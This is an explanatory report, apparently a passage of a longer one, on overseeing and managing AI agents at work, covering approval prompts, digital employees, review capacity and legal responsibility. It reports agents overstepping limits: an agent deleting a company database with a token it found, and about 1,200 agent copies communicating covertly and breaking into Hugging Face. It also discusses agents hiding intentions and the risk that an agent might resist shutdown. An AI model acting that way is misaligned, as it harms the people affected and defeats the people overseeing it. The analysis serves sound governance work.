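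Missing information therefore seems to be a more urgent problem in these tests than similarity between models, and it is easier to fix. It would make a human reviewer fail too. The objection about similarity is stronger for the rarer danger that Trębacz and colleagues mention, where a model hides its intentions, because an approver with the same training might have the same reasons to allow it.

### What is left for people to decide

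Only the user knows which files, branches and accounts a task should cover, so the user still has to state that scope. The approver will block an action that crosses a limit the user has stated in the conversation. But Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation, much as the Meta director's instruction was, so a limit that must always hold belongs in the settings.

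People also review some actions themselves. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for most of their work, but one at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro reads each code review the agent writes before colleagues receive it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, doesn't let the second model approve emails or chat messages to other people. In all three cases, a mistake would affect someone else or be hard to reverse, and the actions are rare enough for a person to check properly.

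Finally, people decide what to do about refusals. In the earlier example, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six of the actions auto mode blocks would be dangerous. A person who reviews only those has far more reason to pay attention than one who is asked to approve every action. But Yan's participants were no more careful when they received fewer prompts, so a user could still approve a blocked action without checking it properly, especially after three refusals have held up the work.

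## Managing an AI agent like a member of staff

Most of the controls described so far apply to one task at a time. A company that keeps an agent running for months also has to decide what the agent's job is, which login it uses, who checks its results and when to replace it. Companies already make these decisions about employees, and some now use the same methods for agents.

An AI agent that fills a role, such as correcting payments, has to use discretion because nobody can write instructions for every case. Employees use discretion too, and their managers can't watch everything they do. Companies have long experience of getting reliable work from people they can only partly observe, and the argument for managing agents like staff is that the same methods should work. This inference is doubtful because some of the methods may rely on things that agents lack, such as a wish to keep their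 job.

### BNY's digital employees

The American bank BNY treats some of its AI agents almost literally as staff. In October 2025, Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that these digital employees had logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. By February 2026 the bank had 134 of them alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). A digital employee can be several agents combined. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* adds that each digital employee has an avatar, a number in the staff directory, and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

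BNY's first digital employee for payments has one narrow task. It reads a vendor's address on an international payment and uses a mapping service to find out, for instance, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. This takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Another digital employee handles clients' questions about transfers that haven't settled. It collects the records and drafts a reply, which a manager reviews.

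These results come from BNY and from Microsoft, which sells software to BNY. Microsoft doesn't report how many mistakes the reviewers caught. The narrow task and the human review could also account for most of the success, so an agent with the same limits but no employee number might do just as well.

Other companies can buy tools for keeping similar records. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, and Workday's Agent System of Record registers them in software that companies use to manage staff.

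### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work, and an agent is whoever carries it out, usually another person. The principal-agent problem is that the agent often knows more about the work than the principal does and may want something different. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses this theory and the law on people who act for others to examine AI agents.

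One of Kolt's examples is an AI agent that is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't specified which websites it can use, when it should ask for consent or whether it can pass work to other agents. Under the law, a human agent can normally appoint a helper only with the consent of the person they act for, or in an emergency when they can't reach that person. A harness could enforce a similar rule by blocking the AI agent from starting helper agents without the user's permission.

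With employees, companies combine incentives, monitoring and penalties, and the penalties allow them to monitor much less. Suppose an employee could gain B by cheating, has a probability p of getting caught and would then lose F. Cheating doesn't pay if:

pF > B

If an auditor checks one expense claim in 50 and a false claim would bring in $500, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is worth more than $25,000. Losing a job can easily cost that much, so the company can leave the other 49 claims unread.

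An AI agent loses nothing it cares about if the company stops using it, so F is effectively zero and the audit protects only the claims that somebody reads. To get the same protection, the company has to check many more actions or use permissions to block the harmful ones.

Kolt considers whether developers could give AI agents interests of their own so that penalties would work, but warns that this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist a shutdown.

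Kolt also argues that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. An AI customer service agent, for example, may give wrong information about a company's policies because it doesn't know how to handle an unfamiliar case. But the PocketOS deletion doesn't fit either description well. The agent was capable enough to find and use a token, and it gained nothing from the deletion. It went too far in trying to finish its task, and a stronger incentive to finish would probably have made this worse.

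Monitoring is difficult too, according to Kolt, because AI agents work fast, some of their tasks are hard to evaluate, and they may do things nobody expects. But an AI agent can automatically record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on a person. A company can therefore have a much fuller record of an agent's work than of an employee's, but may not have enough people to read it.

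*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses the law and management of human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, but argues against applying the same rules directly to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that Kolt doesn't offer concrete technical ways to meet such goals. A company can start by identifying what each method of managing staff prevents, then look for a control that does the same without relying on the agent's self-interest.

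### Job descriptions and logins

An AI agent needs a more explicit job description than an employee does. An employee can work from a short one because they can ask colleagues and learn what the company normally does, while an agent has only its training and whatever its prompt, tools and stored notes contain.

An agent's duties can also expand without anyone deciding that they should. Aquino gives the example of an employee who asks an HR agent about parental leave. The agent might explain the policy, work out whether the employee qualifies, suggest a plan and then start the formal request. By the end, it has gone from giving advice to acting in the company's systems. The job description should specify whether the agent may file requests. If it may not, its account shouldn't have permission to file them, because the job description is only an instruction and the agent might not follow it.

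A separate login for an AI agent lets a company see what the agent did, limit its access and cut it off without locking out a person. If the agent deletes code branches while using a programmer's login, the server's log will record that the programmer deleted them.

Many companies seem to have this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 52% used workload identities, which belong to a program instead of a person, and 43% relied on shared identities. A company whose agents share a login may know that an agent acted but not which one.

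Each copy of an agent also needs its own credential if the company wants to stop one without stopping the rest. At BNY, each copy works within one narrowly defined team so that it doesn't have access to too much information, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered digital employees their own emails*.

A company can update an AI agent's model without changing the agent's login, name or employee number, so even a unique login doesn't show whether the agent has changed. If a new person started using a departed employee's login, the company would treat it as a security problem. An updated model may interpret the same instructions differently, and a change to the prompt or tools can have a similar effect. The agent's record should therefore list the model version, prompt, tools and permissions in use at any time, and the company should test the agent again after a significant change to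 any of them.

### Where the 34% figure comes from

According to the headline of an article by Kihlström (2026), 34% of companies govern their agents like employees. The figure probably comes from Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, which reports the same percentage for a similar claim.

Okta sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems. It commissioned the research firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Apprize360 asked respondents whether their organisation treats its "digital labor force" with "the same level of rigor and vigilance as the human workforce" in security, governance and access management. Among the executives, 34% said it always does.

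The headline is therefore broader than the result. The executives were asked about security and access, but not about job descriptions, managers or performance reviews. The digital labour force in the question included bots and other automated systems as well as AI agents. Because of the word "always", an executive whose company applies the same controls to nearly all its agents might have chosen another answer.

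Okta leaves out "always" in its list of key findings, and later concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents than to people. That doesn't follow, because some of those organisations may apply stricter controls to agents, or the same ones most of the time. The executives also came from an online panel, which isn't a random sample, and even a random sample would give the 34% a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

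Executives may also not know how their companies treat agents. In the same survey, 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used, but 52% of knowledge workers had used AI tools without approval.

Treating agents and people equally isn't necessarily a good goal, because it can give agents too much freedom. A programmer may need broad access, but has a reason to be careful with it because they can lose their job for misusing it. An agent with the same access doesn't have that reason.

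### Managers, money and second signatures

Managers usually know which employees they are responsible for. The equivalent for an agent is an accountable owner, the named person who answers for its access and conduct. The owner may also supervise the agent's work, but the agent needs an owner even when nobody is watching it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that ownership of how agents log in and what they can reach was divided within the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey.

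An agent that does several jobs is especially likely to lack a clear owner. If the parental leave agent files a wrong request, HR, IT, the compliance department and the person in charge of the leave process could each reasonably think one of the others was responsible. One solution is to name a single owner before the agent gets a login, and to suspend the login if that person leaves without a replacement. Naming an owner doesn't settle who is legally responsible for what the agent does.

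Calling the agent an employee may make its manager less careful. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review documents carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them. She doesn't give the size of the effect. But the name is easy to change, and a company can give an agent a login and an owner without calling it a colleague.

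Companies limit how much each employee can spend without approval. A company running several copies of an agent also needs a cap on their combined spending. If 20 copies each have a daily budget of $500, the company can lose $10,000 in a day even though every copy stays within its limit.

In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, agents could make or approve important business decisions in 41% of the organisations, but only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The accounting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics published the survey in December 2026, and EconoTimes reported it in *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*.

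For larger sums, companies often require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. This separation of duties protects against mistakes, because two people rarely make the same one, and against fraud, because two people would have to conspire. BNY uses a version of it for code, in which an agent can find a flaw in a program, write a correction and submit it to a manager for approval (HR Grapevine, 2025).

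If a second copy of the same model approves the first copy's work, it may have the same blind spots. A better second check uses information that the first agent didn't have. For example, a program could compare the bank account on an invoice with the one the supplier registered earlier, or a person could phone the supplier.

Agents with separate duties can also work together in ways their owners didn't intend. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes an incident in July in which about 1,200 copies of an OpenAI system found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that the company's own agents were responsible. The article is an opinion piece by someone who runs a technology company, but the incident suggests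 that separate logins aren't enough. If an agent is supposed to check another's work, the company should also control how the two communicate.

### Probation, reviews and dismissal

A probation period lets a company see how a new employee works before relying on them. An agent can go through a similar trial much faster, because the company can give it hundreds of past cases and compare its answers with the correct ones. An agent that gets 1% of such cases wrong has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without an error, so an agent that gets all 300 right probably has an error rate below 1% on cases of that kind.

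The result applies only to work that resembles the test. The Meta director's agent followed her instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, then deleted emails from her much larger real one. So it makes sense to extend an agent's authority in stages, such as letting it draft replies first, then send routine ones, and only later handle complaints. BNY puts a proposed agent through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations. It also limits the sharing of agents that staff build for themselves. These were private at first, but OpenAI reports that certain teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues.

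Unlike an employee, who finishes probation once, an agent should repeat its trial whenever the company changes the model. This is fairly easy because the new version can take the same 300 tests before it gets the old version's login. Companies can't reuse tests this way with people, who would remember the cases.

After probation, managers usually review an employee's performance once or twice a year, which is too infrequent for an agent. An agent that corrects a payment every 30 seconds around the clock handles about 260,000 in a quarter. With an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about 260 mistakes before a quarterly review. A person who takes six minutes per payment handles about 5,000 in the same period and makes about five mistakes at the same error rate.

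The company should therefore schedule reviews by the number of actions the agent has taken, not by date. If 1% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether the agent has handled 10,000 payments or 260,000. Reading the sample takes five hours at a minute per payment. Sampling works well for common errors, but it will probably miss a single disastrous payment, so large payments still need to be checked before they are made.

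BNY's managers have a live dashboard that shows how much work a digital employee has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and how often reviewers approved its output. Approval rates can be misleading. Reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses that weren't wrong because they were used to doing the work differently, so a low rate may reflect reviewers' habits. A high rate may mean that reviewers have stopped reading carefully, which the company can test by adding a few known errors to the work they receive.

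A review also gives an employee a reason to improve, because it can affect their pay. An agent doesn't improve unless somebody changes its prompt, notes, tools or model. But one change can correct every copy of the agent, while a company with 100 clerks has to retrain each of them.

Copies of the same agent can all make the same mistake. Suppose a company gives a new rule to 100 clerks, each of whom has a 1% chance of misreading it. On average one clerk gets it wrong, and that clerk's work will look different from everyone else's. If 100 copies of an agent also have a 1% chance of misreading the rule, but always interpret it the same way, there is a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but comparing the copies with one another doesn't reveal a mistake they all share. The company can reduce the damage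 by giving a new rule or model to five copies first and checking their work before updating the rest.

Dismissing a careless employee warns other staff, and the replacement probably won't have the same bad habits. Deleting an AI agent doesn't warn other agents, and a new one with the same model, prompt and tools is likely to make the same mistakes. The company has to find out what caused the problem and change it.

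BNY's talent department is developing a formal process for bringing in digital employees, scoring their work and retiring them when a better version arrives. When an organization retires an agent, it needs to remove the agent's access, as it would for a departing employee, and also revoke its tokens and cancel its scheduled tasks. It also needs to check the agent's notes for false information before the next version inherits them.

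### An agent that ran a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave an agent an entire job for *Project Vend*, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they named Claudius. Its prompt, which Willison quotes from in *Project Vend*, resembled a short job description. According to the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the machine's size and a warning against ordering far more than would fit. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

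Claudius did some of the job well. Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It also followed a suggestion to take advance orders for unusual products. But it ignored profitable opportunities and lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

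The prospect of bankruptcy might have made a human shopkeeper refuse these discounts, but for Claudius it was only a sentence in the prompt. A price floor in the payment system would have prevented the losses on the cubes, however persuasive the customers were.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Anthropic says it wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform, and it gave Cash a tool for setting objectives. Claudius also got new tools, including one for creating payment links so that it could collect payment before ordering a product. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

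The business became profitable, and weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. Under Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But The Decoder describes the new hierarchy's results as mixed, because Cash struggled to exercise authority over Claudius.

Anthropic changed the manager, the tools and the models between the two phases, so the comparison can't show how much the manager contributed. The better models may explain most of the improvement. The payment links probably helped too, because they protect the shop from customers who don't pay, even if Claudius is no better at judging people. Cash probably ran on a similar model, so it may have shared Claudius's generosity. Both phases predate the current models, but the experiment is a warning that adding an AI manager doesn't necessarily add independent judgement.

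### How many agents one person can manage

A human manager can add independent judgement, but only for as many agents as they have time to check. A rough limit is:

number of agents = time available for review ÷ (pieces of work per agent × share that needs human review × time per review)

Suppose a manager has four hours a day for review, each agent completes eight pieces of work a day, and a review takes 15 minutes. If every piece needs a review, the manager can handle two agents. If automatic checks and narrow permissions mean that only a quarter of the work needs one, the manager can handle eight. But if the agents then become twice as fast, the number falls to four. So as agents improve, a manager may be able to handle fewer of them, unless their work also becomes easier to check or needs checking less often.

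The company that He and colleagues studied reached this limit. As the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback. Some approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading, but the data can't show this.

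After the order to double output, pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to final acceptance than others of similar size by the same developers. After adopting AI, the developers' managers increased their own coding by about 86%. This may have left them less time to supervise, although the researchers didn't measure that.

The company measured its success by the number of accepted pull requests per developer, which reached 2.09 times its earlier level after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. People were also examining less of the code, which the company's measure didn't track. The researchers recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human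 review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

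| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may take time to discover them. The researchers couldn't measure software quality directly, and their figures leave out programs that companies use only internally.

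Their model combines the output of one stage with the human work of the next. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, this gives:

output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI output raises the total by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%, because people couldn't process the rest. If AI output has already grown tenfold, doubling it again adds almost nothing, while doubling the amount of work people can do nearly doubles the total.

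The equal weights are only an example, and the elasticity describes software development up to early 2026. Better agents could change the elasticity by producing work that needs less review. But at a company where reviewers are already overloaded, adding agents will probably achieve less than making the agents' work quicker to check. Approving more work without reading it would also raise the number of releases, but the manager would then no longer be managing the agents.

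## Who answers for what an agent does

A manager who approves an agent's work without reading it may still have to answer for it. Asking who is responsible for an agent's mistake can mean asking who caused the harm, who must explain it inside the organisation, or who is legally liable, and the answers can differ.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for $40,000 arrives from Northfield Packaging, but the agent matches it to Northfield Packing, a former supplier. An accounts clerk approves a prompt that reads "Pay Northfield, invoice 2291, $40,000". The money goes to the former supplier, which is bankrupt and can't return it.

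The loss has several causes. It would not have happened if the agent had matched the invoice correctly, if the clerk had refused, if the prompt's designer had shown the supplier's full name, or if somebody had deleted the old record.

The agent's accountable owner, perhaps the head of accounts, has to explain the loss. Even if the owner made no mistake that day, they have to find out what went wrong, report it to the finance director and make sure somebody fixes it.

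The company is probably legally liable, and it still owes Northfield Packaging $40,000 whichever employee was careless. It may be able to recover some of the money from the firm that sold it the agent, depending on their contract. The agent helped cause the loss, but it has no money to pay damages.

### Whether approval makes a person responsible

The clerk who approved the payment was one of the causes, but they deserve blame only if they had the information, time, skill and authority to refuse.

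The name on the screen fitted both suppliers, so the clerk didn't have enough information to tell them apart. The clerk could perhaps have found the account number elsewhere, but that takes time. If the clerk receives 160 requests in an eight-hour day, there are three minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. Whoever set that workload effectively decided that the clerk would approve many payments unchecked.

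Skill is less of a problem here, since an accounts clerk can compare two account numbers. It is more of a problem when someone who can't program has to approve an agent's code. The clerk can lack the authority to refuse a payment even when the screen has a "refuse" button, for example if a manager routinely overrules the clerk's refusals or judges the clerk by how many payments go out.

A clerk who lacks one of these four things may still be to blame, because someone who knows they can't check the payments properly should usually tell their manager. If the clerk had all four and clicked without looking, it is fair to hold them responsible, but this doesn't clear the people who designed the prompt or left the old record in place.

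It also helps to ask what other people would have done in the same position. About six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is stronger evidence of a problem with approval prompts than of a fault in any one tester. A company that replaces a clerk after such a mistake will probably see the next clerk repeat it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can serve a purpose similar to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

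One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

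In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane crashed less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

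Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Any failure after that counts as the pilot's. The seller of the payment agent could similarly argue that its product worked, because the agent asked for approval and the clerk gave it.

Elish accepts that the operators made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and doesn't claim that they were blameless. The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

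Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the error to the software. An operator is in a much weaker position when reporters want an explanation the same day.

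### Whether naming someone improves care

Companies can still benefit from naming a responsible person, because that person then has a reason to check the agent's work, ask for a better screen and object to an impossible workload. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way.

But responsibility improves care only if the person can do something useful with it. Suppose a check takes effort worth k to the clerk and lowers the chance of a wrong payment from p₀ to p₁, and the clerk loses F if a wrong payment goes out. The check is worth making if:

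(p₀ − p₁)F > k

If checking a payment takes effort the clerk values at $3 and lowers the chance of a mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the clerk has a reason to check when a mistake would cost them more than about $3,300. If the clerk can't find out which account the money is going to, checking doesn't lower the chance of a mistake, and no penalty is large enough to make it worthwhile. A harsher penalty might then lead the clerk to refuse every payment or look for another job.

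The company should therefore give responsibility to people who can make mistakes less likely. The clerk can improve one payment at a time, while the head of accounts can have a program compare the account number on every invoice with the supplier's record. It makes more sense, then, for the head of accounts to answer for repeated mistakes.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Its main rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

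1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The second requirement is weak because awareness doesn't guarantee attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. The fifth requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave them in an unsafe state.

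Deployers, the Act's term for companies that use these systems, have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, although a regulator could reasonably argue that a clerk with three minutes for a five-minute check lacks the necessary support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to oversight can do it.

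These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act covers AI systems in regulated products. Annex III covers particular uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk. One that pays suppliers or writes ordinary software probably would not, so most of the agents that researchers have studied fall outside Article 14.

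The duties are also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent whose maker replaces its model every few months could quickly lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

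Articles 14 and 26 set out what companies have to do before and during use, but not who compensates someone harmed by a mistake. Courts mostly settle that under older law.

### When a company's chatbot is wrong

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada later refused the refund because, according to another page on its website, it didn't accept applications after the trip.

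Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

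To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the information caused a loss. Under this test, a company isn't automatically liable whenever its chatbot is wrong. But the tribunal didn't explain how much checking would have been enough, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

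Higher courts have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misleading claims its chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

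*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) places the Munich case in an older dispute over whether an internet company is more like a telephone network, which isn't liable for what callers say, or a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. A search engine that lists other people's pages has some claim to be like the telephone network, but that claim is much weaker when its own model writes a sentence that appears on none of those pages.

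### When an agent acts

All three rulings concern false statements. Agents can also take actions, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database, and Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) points out that these actions bring in the law of agency, contract, negligence and computer access.

Two rules about human representatives may be especially important. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a company can be bound by apparent authority if its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that a representative may act for it. A supplier who negotiates with an agent on a company's ordering page could argue that the company had presented the agent as able to agree a price. Under the second rule, ratification, if an agent exceeds its budget by ordering 500 boxes and the company knowingly keeps the benefit of the order, a court may treat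 the company as having authorised it.

The seller of an agent, as well as the customer who uses it, can face a claim over its results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, the court allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers who used it. The court didn't decide in that ruling whether Workday had discriminated.

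American courts have said less about who is liable when an AI agent causes harm than some headlines suggest. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's site. Vaughn, in *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, interprets the ruling as making users, rather than developers, liable for what their agents do.

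That interpretation is probably too broad. Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's agent off its site, and a ruling on whether Perplexity may send it there doesn't settle who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing. Alex Goryachev also notes that the ruling isn't final and binds only the federal district courts in the Ninth Circuit.

It is getting harder to escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Baker McKenzie reports that a recent California law bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm. The firm expects accountability generally to fall on the company and its people. A court may still have to divide the loss between the company that used the agent and the one that built it.

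In the payment case, Northfield Packaging would claim its money from the company and have little reason to pursue the clerk. The clerk is more likely to face a disciplinary hearing, and no court would then consider whether the screen was misleading. The moral crumple zone may therefore be a bigger danger inside companies than in lawsuits over agents.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published a framework with unusually detailed advice on how to divide responsibility inside a company. The government announced it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

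The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), divides the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor them. Security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems. In the payment case, the product team would be responsible for the vague prompt, and the clerk would be expected to report it.

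The framework also gives an example from the accounting firm PwC, which uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. One person owns the use of the system and must make sure it has suitable human oversight. The technical team answers for its design and monitoring, and specialists must check a draft before using it. Everyone involved has some power to carry out the duty they are given.

IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't provide records of what its agent did, the company should consider another product or give the agent less access. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a small business may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

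The framework recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, before an agent takes them, and that companies check whether the approvals still work. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything in two seconds deserves a closer look, although the cases may just be easy.

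IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when no supervisor is available to approve it. An invoice handled by the payment agent might then wait until Monday, but that is usually a smaller problem than sending $40,000 to the wrong company.

### Guidance and deadlines in the United States

US federal cybersecurity and national security agencies have also issued guidance on agents. Baker McKenzie takes it as a sign that companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. Giving each agent its own login would help companies explain what it did. A claimant could argue that a company was careless to ignore the guidance, even though it is not law.

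The White House has focused on the companies that develop AI. In December 2026 it announced deadlines for leading AI companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

These measures affect most deployed agents only indirectly. An auditor might find a weakness in how a developer tests or monitors a model, and fixing it could make every agent that uses the model safer. But the deadlines apply to those AI companies, not to the many businesses that run agents built on their models. They won't lead an auditor to check the payment company's approval prompt, which leaves out half of the supplier's name.

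### Records for a dispute

After the wrong payment, the company, the clerk, the supplier and the seller of the agent may each give a different account. The table lists records that would help settle the main questions.

| Question | Useful record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who let the agent make payments? | The permission, with its limits, its dates and the name of the person who granted it | Whether that person understood how much it allowed |
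| What did the agent do? | The exact payment order, the account number and the agent's own login | Why the model chose the wrong supplier |
| What did the clerk know? | A copy of the approval prompt as it appeared | Whether the clerk read or understood it |
| Could the clerk have refused? | The number of waiting requests, the time spent on each and what happened after earlier refusals | Pressure that nobody wrote down |
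| Did anyone try to limit the loss? | The time of the first alert and of each attempt to recall the money | Whether a faster attempt would have worked |

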